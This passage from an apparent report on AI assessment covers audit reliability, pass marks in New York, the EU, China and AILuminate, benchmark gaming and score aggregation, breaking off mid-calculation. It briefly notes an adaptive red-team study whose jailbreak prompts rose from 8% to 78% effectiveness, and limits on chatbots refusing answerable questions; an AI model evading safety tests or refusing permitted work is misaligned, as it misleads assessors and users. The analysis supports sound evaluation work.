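McCormack and Bendechache object that manually assessed standards do not suit systems as complex as AI. This objection applies to some extent to every method above. A supplier may update a model a week after the audit, and a single product may contain parts from several companies, none of which can answer every question about it. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's responsible-AI research network, RAi UK, adds that evaluations take so much manual work that they create bottlenecks. Audits are also expensive for small firms and can turn into box-ticking.

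Automation would help with logs, version records and repeated tests, but people would still have to decide what to look for. RAi UK concludes that people must still link principles to measurable factors case by case. For example, software could confirm every night that the bank's feedback channel is online, but somebody would still have to notice that refused applicants cannot use it.

Evidence about processes is also useful in its own right, especially for judging accountability. If nobody at the bank has the duty and the power to correct a wrongful refusal, the bank is not accountable, however accurate its model. A document that assigns the duty is close to direct evidence of accountability, particularly if the assessor can also see refusals that the person in charge has overturned.

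Social impact needs process evidence because the effects may take years to appear. At launch, an assessor can check only whether the company has looked for likely harms and has a plan for responding to them. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021) similarly presents auditing as a continuous process in which the auditor makes sure that people have asked the right questions. Continuous auditing also includes monitoring what the system produces, so checking paperwork alone is not enough.

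Judging human oversight by documents alone is harder to defend, because part of the outcome can be tested. The bank could insert deliberately wrong recommendations into its officers' work and count how many they catch. The result would depend on how obvious the errors were, but it would reveal more than a description of the expertise an officer needs.

### What practitioners report

McCormack and colleagues held structured one-hour interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own networks. All worked for organisations that already relied on AI in their core business. The table shows how many interviewees raised each of several points about assessment.

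| Point raised | Participants (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Explaining AI models is a key challenge | 13 |
| No AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI | 11 |
| Too much reliance on good faith and assumptions | 11 |
| Blind faith in the compliance of third parties | 10 |
| Unclear lines of responsibility | 10 |
| No AI assessment tools | 8 |
| ISO standards no longer sufficient; real-time technical assessment needed | 3 |
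| Auditors under financial pressure to sign off compliance | 2 |

The complaints about good faith and third parties apply directly to self-assessment. A company that buys an AI component often has no practical way to check the supplier's assurance, so one optimistic questionnaire can affect the answers in several others. Far fewer people, only three, said that ISO standards are out of date, and only two mentioned pressure on auditors.

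These figures show only what came up in conversation, so they are not rates for the industry. Six of the 15 participants worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, and none was a machine-learning engineer. Several worked in marketing, customer support or business development and may not have known which standards and tools existed.

*Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence* (Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev, 2023) reviews 50 articles, selected from 2,103 search results, across information systems, computer science, law and social science. It identifies seven challenges, grouped into ethical implications, regulatory gaps and socio-technical limitations. For example, assessors do not know which ethical standard to apply or when a system is safe enough. Trade secrets can also prevent assessment, as when the company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, did not disclose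 its calculations for audit.

Brecker and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which designers wait for regulation while policymakers hesitate because they are unsure what the technology can do. Their search ended in January 2022, before the AI Act became law. The Act has since eased the legal part of the problem, but the ethical questions remain.

### Do independent assessors agree?

A grade that depends on judgement can be checked by having two assessors grade the same system separately. This tests what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls inter-rater reliability, the extent to which auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recommends periodic reviews of consistency between certifiers. Nobody appears to have published inter-rater reliability figures for ALTAI, VDE SPEC 90012 or MISSION KI, so the available data come from related exercises.

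The Transparency Index has the largest set of double-scored decisions. In 2025 its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in earlier editions. Some of that agreement is chance, because most initial scores were zeros. If each scorer awarded points about 31% of the time, roughly the average before companies responded, they would agree on 57% of decisions by chance. Correcting for this gives an agreement score of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is still good. But the scorers belonged to one team and worked from the same collected information.

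Assessors who each do their own search could also disagree because they start with different information. When Wan and colleagues compared their own search with the AI agent's, the agent had found additional material on an average of 13 indicators per company and had missed material on 8.

Graded scales are harder to apply consistently. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two assessors rate the strength of security controls from 0 to 3, using two frozen copies of software projects. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases, and their ratings were within one level of each other in 29. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalises large differences. Thirty cases rated by two people is a small sample, and security controls are probably easier to inspect than accountability.

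Under MISSION KI, a high protection need requires an A, so even a one-level difference in the combined grade can separate a pass from a fail. In the security study, assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a safeguard, such as a vulnerability scan, but nothing in the software enforced it. A standard could prevent many of these disagreements by specifying, for each grade, whether a written description is enough or the assessor must see the safeguard working.

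## Setting the pass mark

MISSION KI can fail a system because it sets a required grade, which most of the methods described so far do not. Without one, a test result only describes how the system performed. If a melanoma detector finds 92 of every 100 cancers, a hospital can compare it with a rival product, but nobody can say whether it passes until someone decides how many it must find.

That decision is partly about harm. Suppose 100,000 people use the detector in a year and 200 of them have melanoma. A minimum sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 90% allows 20 missed cancers, and a minimum of 95% allows 10. A statistician can work out these numbers, but not whether a cheaper test justifies missing ten more cancers. The stricter minimum can also cause harm, because a developer can often find more cancers only by accepting more false alarms, which lead to more people having harmless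 moles cut out.

New York City, the EU, China and the non-profit MLCommons have each handled this decision differently.

### New York: a ratio without a pass mark

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

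The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. If the tool selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them.

The law and its rules fix the formula, the groups and the maximum age of the audit. They also set fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. But they set no minimum ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" produces a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

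Many readers of such an audit will compare its ratios with the four-fifths rule, a threshold of 0.8 from US employment law. A ratio below 0.8 creates a presumption that the process may have a disparate impact and deserves investigation, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law. The ratio alone cannot prove discrimination or rule it out.

In the city's other worked example, a tool selected 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%) and 215 of 412 white men (52.2%). The ratio of these rates is 0.806, which just passes, as the bank's did in the loan example. If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, the ratio would have been 0.797. It also selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.789, and selecting one more would have raised that to 0.90.

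The rule doesn't adjust for sample size. If the tool treated everyone alike, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Black and white men in about one in 70 samples, and a gap as large as the one for Native American women in more than a third of samples. The ratio that passes is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference than the ratio that fails. To deal with small groups, the city lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In the example, this would remove the only ratio below 0.8.

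For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether any of these applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether there should have been one, which is the situation the study's title refers to.

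Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report with two ratios under 0.8. The likely reason is that a low ratio, though lawful under the city's rules, could help somebody bring a federal case. These accounts don't prove that employers hid bad results, but they are consistent with selective publication. If employers are publishing selectively, the city has an unofficial pass mark anyway, and it influences which audits the public sees.

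Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

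Stricter enforcement should produce more reports, but it will not establish which ratio is unacceptable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to interpret the evidence. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who built software for these audits, list the impact ratios among the matters that other cities should reconsider before copying the law.

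### The EU: an "appropriate" level

The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, so each provider has to propose a figure and defend it. Two suppliers of melanoma detectors could set minimum sensitivities of 90% and 95%, each for plausible reasons, and a hospital choosing between them would have to judge those reasons.

Providers have even more to choose when they test robustness. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) notes that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. A provider must therefore decide which changes to test, such as a cheaper camera or older patients, and how large a drop to allow. Because the EU has postponed the obligations, authorities have not yet had to judge such choices.

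### China: fixed numbers

Chinese regulators have gone furthest in specifying figures. The current ones are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public, and supports the process companies use to file and register them. It is based on TC260-003, a technical document issued in February 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. One limit dates back to an October 2023 draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which blacklisted any data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content.

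| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, size not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's outputs | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 listed risks |
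| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The main text requires the 5% limit for sources and the 90% rate for outputs. The other pass marks and the sample sizes come from an appendix labelled "for reference".

The two refusal rates work well together because a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything, which would meet the 95% minimum but fail the 5% maximum. A model is also not penalised for refusing more than 95% of unsafe requests, whereas under the default band of Raza and colleagues, a model scores lower if it refuses too many.

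The 90% rate is easier to criticise, because it pools all 31 risks. The question bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination. In a bank of 2,000, a model that gave discriminatory answers to all 50 and acceptable answers to the rest would score about 97.5%. A sample of 1,000 is also small for a sharp cut-off. A model that answers 89% of questions acceptably has roughly a one-in-six chance of passing. With a pass mark of 92%, a model whose true rate is below 90% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

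The tests are also less uniform than they appear. The standard fixes the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions, so two companies that both report 90% may have faced tests of very different difficulty. The list of risks is a political choice. It includes privacy violations and discrimination, but it starts with inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Another government could adopt the sample sizes and paired refusal rates without the list.

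CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's text. The translators say in a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition between Chinese AI companies.

### AILuminate: a pass mark that moves

MLCommons took a different approach with its chatbot benchmark, AILuminate, described in *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The tester prompts a chatbot in 12 hazard categories, ranging from violent crime to unqualified medical or financial advice. A group of specialised AI models judges whether each response violates written guidelines, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of responses that violate them.

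Most grades depend on how this score compares with a reference system's. MLCommons takes the two best performers among "accessible" models, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The last column below assumes a reference score of 2%.

| Grade | Boundary | With a reference score of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% violating responses or fewer, whatever the reference score | Up to 0.1% |
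| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference score | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | More than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times | Above 1%, below 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times | From 3% to below 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

MLCommons' English results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its outputs, so the better grade applies only if the buyer also uses the filter.

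On a relative scale, the middle grades are always achievable, because somebody has already built a small, open model that scores that well. The scale also gets stricter as those models improve, but this means a product's grade can change when the product has not. A chatbot with 1.6% violating responses is Good against a reference score of 2% and Fair if the reference falls to 1%. If the reference models are weak, a dangerous chatbot can be graded Good. MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. It has also moved the grade boundaries. The worst rating began at four times the reference in the trial version of April 2024, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). It now begins at three times the reference.

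The evaluator's errors limit how finely the scale can divide systems. MLCommons designed its evaluator to let few dangerous responses through, and as a result it flags many harmless ones. The reference system is scored with the same bias, which Ghosh and colleagues argue makes the false flags matter less for grades, but this only partly corrects the problem. Suppose the evaluator adds one percentage point to every score. A chatbot with a true rate of 1%, against a reference of 2%, should get a Very Good. The measured rates are 2% and 3%, a ratio of 0.67, so it gets a Good. If the evaluator wrongly flags more than one harmless response in a thousand, even a flawless chatbot will usually miss Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error for one system can span several grades.

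### Shared methods, separate thresholds

In their 2024 survey, McCormack and Bendechache call for both universal metrics and criteria made for each use, which seem to conflict. Bisconti and Galisai offer a way to satisfy both with two kinds of standard. Horizontal standards, which apply to AI in every field, would set the methods: how to run a family of robustness tests, what to document and what to log. Sectoral standards would add the operating conditions and thresholds for one field. They point out that a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

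Their example of a sectoral standard is a profile for software that helps doctors decide which patients to see first. It would take its tests from the horizontal standard and add a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears). These minimums would apply to a stated range of prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

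The melanoma detector shows why prevalence belongs in the rule. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90%. Among 100,000 members of the public, 200 of whom have melanoma, it finds 190 cancers and raises 9,980 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. Among 100,000 patients whom doctors have already referred, 10,000 of whom have melanoma, it finds 9,500 cancers and raises 9,000 false alarms, so about half its warnings are correct. The software and its two rates are the same in both groups, but a threshold that makes sense in the clinic could send it large numbers of healthy people if the product were also sold as a phone app.

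The division of work is sound for thresholds but less clear-cut for metrics. A horizontal standard cannot choose one fairness metric for every field. It can, however, define each formula once, so that "false-positive rate" means the same thing in a bank and a hospital, and leave the choice of metric to the sectoral committee. Bisconti and Galisai allow for this by letting their profiles add their own metrics.

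### Delay, gaps and tuning to the test

One obvious objection is that every field needs its own committee, which takes time, and companies will sell products in the meantime. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard can require staged release. The provider would start with limited exposure and safeguards, then expand while monitoring for early signs of harm. This mostly postpones the decision, because somebody still has to say how many bad outcomes should halt the expansion. But a number that triggers an investigation is probably easier to agree on than one that bans a product, and the monitoring would supply evidence for the eventual pass mark.

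Dividing the rules between two sets of standards can also leave gaps. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology may each assume the other is checking something. They recommend training staff in both areas and making the authorities cooperate. New York already has a version of this problem, because the city department oversees the publication of impact ratios but has no threshold to apply. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination cases, but *Null Compliance* explains that it would normally need to pursue a complaint to obtain those ratios.

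The most serious objection is that companies will adjust their systems or their results to meet the threshold. Researchers have long found that measurements become less reliable when decisions depend on them, especially near the cut-off. *Null Compliance* gives the examples of school graduation scores and the significance levels that scientists need for publication. In the city's worked example, an employer whose tool had selected 94 Black men could raise the ratio from 0.797 to 0.806 by interviewing one more, without changing the tool.

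Repeated testing is another way for a model to pass. If the Chinese model with the 89% rate took three independent tests and its provider submitted the best result, its chance of passing would rise from about one in six to two in five. The Chinese standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. That is sensible engineering, but if the official assessment reuses those questions, the score will overstate how well the model handles new ones.

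MLCommons has the most developed defences against gaming. It hides its official prompts, and it keeps the details of its evaluator secret so that nobody can build the evaluator into a chatbot as a filter. Companies may not tune a system to selectively refuse the test's topics, and any system they advertise with a grade must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. A violation can lead to a permanent ban. However, the secrecy also prevents a company with a poor grade from inspecting the evaluator that produced it.

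Companies can still keep their systems out of the published results. For the French-language test, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. A fixed set of prompts also tests a system far less well than a determined attacker would. In an exploratory study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval used software to adapt its prompts to the target model, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

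Gaming is a reason to refresh tests, limit retries and check products in use. It is a weaker reason not to set a threshold, because New York set none and its published results may still be skewed around 0.8.

### Where a threshold can come from

The attempts above, and the gaps in them, suggest several ways to arrive at a number.

- Work back from the harm. If a health service will accept at most 10 missed melanomas among 200, the minimum sensitivity is 95%. Critics can then attack the 10 directly. This is the most transparent method, but it needs evidence linking the metric to what happens to people, and that evidence is scarce.
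- Match current practice. A committee could require the detector to do at least as well as the dermatologists it would replace. Patients would then be no worse off on that measure. However, someone has to test the dermatologists under the same conditions, and in hiring or lending the current practice may itself be discriminatory.
- Compare with the best available systems, as AILuminate does. The result is achievable and keeps up with the technology, but it cannot show that the best available is good enough.
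- Adopt an existing convention, such as four-fifths. Employers and lawyers already know it, and results become comparable at once. The number may still be wrong for the new use, and this one needs a separate test for small samples.
- Negotiate. A committee can settle on a round figure that industry will accept, which is quick and makes compliance more likely. The risk is that the companies to be tested help to choose the number. The organisations that drafted the Chinese standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

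A committee can use more than one of these. For the melanoma detector, it could take the dermatologists' sensitivity as a floor, use the count of missed cancers to decide whether that floor is high enough, and then test whether any product on the market reaches it. If none does, the committee should resist lowering the threshold just so that one passes. It could publish the threshold anyway and allow only supervised trials until a detector meets it.

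## Combining separate scores into one verdict

A melanoma detector can find enough cancers to pass its test and still leak patients' records. An assessor who tests several properties gets a list of results, but a buyer or an authority usually wants one answer. An aggregation rule turns the list into that answer, and two reasonable rules can rank different systems first based on the same results.

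### How one property affects another

Developers cannot treat each property separately, because changing one often changes another. To protect privacy, for example, an organisation can add random noise to the statistics it publishes, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose a hospital publishes how many cancers its detector missed in each group of patients, and the noise typically shifts a count by 5. That is an error of 5% if the true count is 100, and 50% if it is 10. The noise protects both groups, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the detector is unfair to the smaller one.

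*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) reports scores that show a trade-off between privacy and robustness. The scores come from DecodingTrust, a set of tests that rated eight language models from 2023 on eight properties, each out of 100. GPT-4 averaged 76.5 on the three robustness tests and a small version of Llama-2 averaged 60.7, but on privacy Llama-2 scored 97.4 and GPT-4 66.1. A buyer who chose GPT-4 over Llama-2 would have gained about 16 points of robustness and lost about 31 of privacy. This comparison of two finished products doesn't prove that making a model more robust makes it less private. Alpaca, another model in the tests, scored lower than either of them on both properties.

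Properties can also improve together. Steinle notes that interpretable models may be fairer. For example, a bank that can read its model's rules is more likely to notice a rule that uses postcode as a stand-in for race. In the earlier loan example, a more accurate model also nearly halved the gap in precision between the two groups.

### Four aggregation rules

Suppose assessors score two systems from 0 to 1 on fairness, robustness and transparency. System X gets 0.95, 0.40 and 0.81, and system Y gets 0.70 on each. The assessors could combine these scores in four ways:

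- Weighted mean: multiply each score by its weight and add the results. The weights sum to 1, and equal weights give the plain mean.
- Geometric mean: multiply the scores together and take the root, which is the cube root for three scores.
- Minimum: use the lowest score.
- Separate pass marks: set a threshold for each property and fail any system that misses one, as the bicycle-helmet rule does.

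| Rule | System X | System Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.81)/3 = 0.72 | 0.70 | X |
| Weighted mean, robustness counts for half | 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.64 | 0.70 | Y |
| Geometric mean | ∛(0.95 × 0.40 × 0.81) ≈ 0.675 | 0.70 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | Y |
| Separate pass marks, all 0.60 | Fails on robustness | Passes | Y |

Both the plain mean and the geometric mean let a strength make up for a weakness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide by the OECD and the JRC for people who build indices that rank countries, calls this compensability. Under the plain mean, a gain in fairness raises the combined score as much as the same gain in robustness. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in X's robustness raises it about 2.4 times as much as the same gain in X's fairness, so X's supplier has a reason to fix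 the weakest property first.

A small change in the weights would reverse X's lead on the plain mean. If fairness and transparency share the remaining weight equally, X wins only while robustness counts for less than 37.5%, and equal weighting already gives robustness 33.3%. The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are essentially value judgements.

Separate pass marks can still reject a balanced system like Y. Marks of 0.80 for fairness and transparency and 0.35 for robustness would pass X and fail Y. The handbook also describes a "non-compensatory" method for cases where a gain on one property should not offset a loss on another. The method compares systems in pairs and adds up the weights of the properties on which each system is better. With equal weights, X would win by two properties to one, because the method ignores the size of the differences.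 A committee worried about X's 0.40 for robustness would therefore get little help from it.

### How Confiance.ai builds a score

Confiance.ai, a French state-funded programme for safety-critical AI, has made one of the more serious attempts at an overall score. Delaborde (2022) presented its plan to define a trustworthiness score, try it on the programme's own use cases and pass it on for standardisation. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method in four steps.

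1. Build a tree of attributes. The root is the overall score, and the leaves are properties specific enough to assess. The choice of leaves depends on the use, the operating conditions and the people involved.
2. Choose a metric or another way of assessing each leaf.
3. Convert every result to a common scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the requirement. The conversion reflects what the stakeholders value. For a melanoma detector, they might care more about a rise in sensitivity from 90% to 95% than about one from 70% to 75%.
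4. Combine the converted scores, moving up the tree, with larger weights for the attributes that matter more to the stakeholders.

For the third step, Mattioli and colleagues recommend a technique called MACBETH. Experts describe the difference in attractiveness between two levels of performance in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and software finds numbers that fit their answers. Weights can be derived from answers to similar questions. If experts consider a rise from 0 to 1 in robustness twice as valuable as the same rise in fairness or in transparency, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

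The OECD handbook describes a simpler method, budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. It works for up to about 10 or 12 indicators, but the task becomes too hard with more. Averaging the experts' answers can hide a disagreement. If one expert gives robustness 30 points out of 100 and another gives it 70, the average is 50. But if each split the remaining points equally among the other indicators, the first expert would prefer X and the second would prefer Y.

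A weighted mean also assumes that the attributes are independent. Mattioli and colleagues call this a major limitation and propose the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of attributes as well as to each one alone. Suppose a committee gives each of the three properties a weight of one third, but gives fairness and transparency together only 0.5 instead of two thirds, because it thinks they are worth less in a system that isn't robust. All three of X's scores are at least 0.40, so the first 0.40 counts in full. Fairness and transparency both exceed that by at least 0.41, which is multiplied by 0.5. Fairness alone has a further 0.14, which is multiplied by one third. The total is about 0.65, so Y wins.

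The drawback is that the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of criteria, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) notes. Three properties need six weights, and the EU's seven requirements would need 126, more than most experts could set consistently.

The aggregation step was still unfinished in 2023. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) proposed basing it on tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. But the programme's 2025 *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, for AI components that help inspect welds, used an ordinary weighted mean. Performance counts for 30%, robustness for 25%, recognising unsuitable images for 20% and expressing uncertainty for 15%. Coping with unfamiliar types of weld and with gradual changes in the images count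 for 5% each.

The protocol's scores are fairly easy to interpret. A component that always answers "unknown" scores about 10 out of 100, and one with roughly 3% errors scores about 90. However, a component with full marks on the first four attributes and none on the last two would also score 90, even though it couldn't handle a new type of weld. The team also refined the weights after seeing how its invented reference solutions scored. This is a sensible way to find faults in a formula, but the resulting weights reflect more than the experts' priorities. If a standards committee did the same with real products, it could end up choosing which product wins.

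The score also covers less than the original 2023 tree, which had an ethics branch that included fairness, privacy and accountability. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, the programme's later review by Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, lists six main attributes: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. The weld protocol has only technical attributes. This is reasonable because fairness hardly matters for welds, but the protocol provides no evidence that the method can combine a fairness score with a robustness score. According to IRT SystemX (2025), the institute behind the programme, a new European Trustworthy AI Association is meant to maintain the programme's methods.

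### Do the weights decide the winner?

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under different assumptions before anyone relies on it. The builder can drop indicators one at a time, allow for errors in the data, fill in missing values differently, change the conversion to a common scale, and try other weights and aggregation rules. X narrowly leads on the plain mean, but Y wins if the builder drops fairness (0.70 to 0.605) or transparency (0.70 to 0.675). X stays ahead only if the builder drops robustness, X's weakest property. If every combination of weights is equally likely, X wins about 60% of the time.

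Steinle turns this kind of check into a score by drawing thousands of sets of weights at random and reporting how often each model comes first. Users who care more about privacy can make the draw favour sets that give it more weight. Without such a preference, Llama-2 came first in 56.3% of draws on DecodingTrust, while GPT-4 led with 44.8% on TrustLLM, another set of trustworthiness tests.

Steinle also argues that a model that never comes first should not count as trustworthy, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one model scores 1 and 0 on two properties, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. The third never has the highest weighted mean, whatever the weights, but each of the others fails completely on one property.

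Rankings of language models use several of these rules. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares the mean, the median, majority voting between pairs of models, and the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each test, averaged across tests. It found that training a model on the test material manipulates the mean more easily than the mean win rate. A large gain on a few tests can raise the mean a lot, but it raises the win rate only to the extent that the model overtakes more rivals on those tests.

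But a win rate also depends on who the rivals are. The OECD handbook gives an example using a points system that, when there are no ties, ranks entrants in the same order as their mean win rate. Four countries score 13, 12, 11 and 6. When the lowest-scoring country is removed, the other three score 6, 7 and 8, so their order reverses. A certificate based on such a rule would be hard to defend, because a product could lose it when a weak competitor withdrew.

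Several recent benchmarks report how their rankings change under other rules for combining scores. They usually measure the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on nine metrics for financial tasks. Its tau stayed at 0.974 or above when the team dropped a metric, rebalanced the groups of metrics or used the median, and the same three models always led. The ranking in *BankerToolBench* (2026) was also fairly stable, with a tau of 0.944 when the team gave all criteria equal weight. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models led under every composite rule, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

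*BenchScope* (2026) found a much less stable leader in a ranking of more than 4,500 models on six tests. Random weights changed the top model in 38% of trials, and 23 different models reached first place. Two of the tests had a correlation of 0.96, so the ranking nearly counted the same ability twice. Removing one of them left the ranking mostly unchanged, with a tau of 0.946, but the leader fell to fourth. A buyer who cares only about which model is best therefore can't rely much on a high tau. The choice of tests affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did.

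These four benchmarks mostly test abilities, which tend to improve together. Trustworthiness scores may well be less stable, because safety benchmarks often rank models differently. The table applies four rules to the DecodingTrust scores for three of the models.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 69.2 | 72.5 | **74.7** |
| Geometric mean | 67.8 | 71.1 | **71.2** |
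| Weighted mean, 60% on robustness | **71.9** | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| Minimum | 41.0 | **47.0** | 40.6 |

Each of the three models comes first under at least one rule for combining scores. The models are old, but the winner can change with the rule whenever products have different strengths. Two of the winning margins are only 0.1 points, so small errors in the tests could change those results.

### One label or a profile

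The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who want one overall score, and "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The aggregators have a good practical argument. A hospital manager who receives eight results for each melanoma detector still has to buy one, and will combine the results somehow, probably with weights that nobody writes down. Critics can at least examine a published formula. A single label is also easier to compare and advertise, so it may give suppliers a reason to improve.

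A single label can hide a failure. On the German A-to-G scale, an A on one criterion and a G on another average out to a D, so the buyer can't see that the product missed one criterion entirely. The OECD warns that users often misinterpret composite indexes because it is unclear how the indexes were built.

A profile reports each score separately. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores a system on five dimensions: transparency, safety and security, usability, how well its developers have characterised its performance, and how well they have measured its bias and robustness. A user can compare each score with what a particular task needs. But a profile often doesn't settle which system to choose. If a buyer rejects only the models in DecodingTrust that another model beats on every property, seven of the eight remain. Each supplier can also advertise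 the dimension on which its system scores best.

For a legal or safety verdict, separate pass marks seem the better rule, because they need no weights and a high score on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. With pass marks of 0.60, X would fail whatever its mean score. Buyers could then rank the products that pass, using weights suited to their own needs. If a label must show a single grade, it could show the lowest of the separate grades, though suppliers would then get no credit for improving anything else. When providers combine scores, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) recommends that they declare and justify their weights and rules in a standard format, so that authorities can compare providers and follow changes over time.

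When each test has its own pass mark, every extra test is another chance to fail a sound product by mistake. If each of eight tests wrongly fails a sound product 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about a third of sound products will fail at least one.

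## Getting the same result twice

Any test will sometimes fail a sound product or pass a bad one. A standard has to keep these errors rare enough that independent laboratories usually reach the same verdict on the same system. This is hard for the bank's loan model, because its selection-rate ratio of 0.806 is just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

### The margin of error around 0.806

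The model approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group B and 620 of 1,000 in group A. Another 2,000 applicants from the same population would give slightly different rates, so 0.806 is only an estimate of the model's true ratio. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a ratio of two rates, the usual calculation works with logarithms:

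1. Find the standard error of the ratio's logarithm from the numbers of approvals and applicants: √(1/500 − 1/1,000 + 1/620 − 1/1,000) = 0.040.
2. Multiply it by 1.96, the number of standard errors on each side that covers 95% of a normal distribution. The result is 0.079.
3. Convert back from logarithms: e^0.079 = 1.082. Dividing 0.806 by 1.082 gives the lower limit, 0.75, and multiplying gives the upper limit, 0.87.

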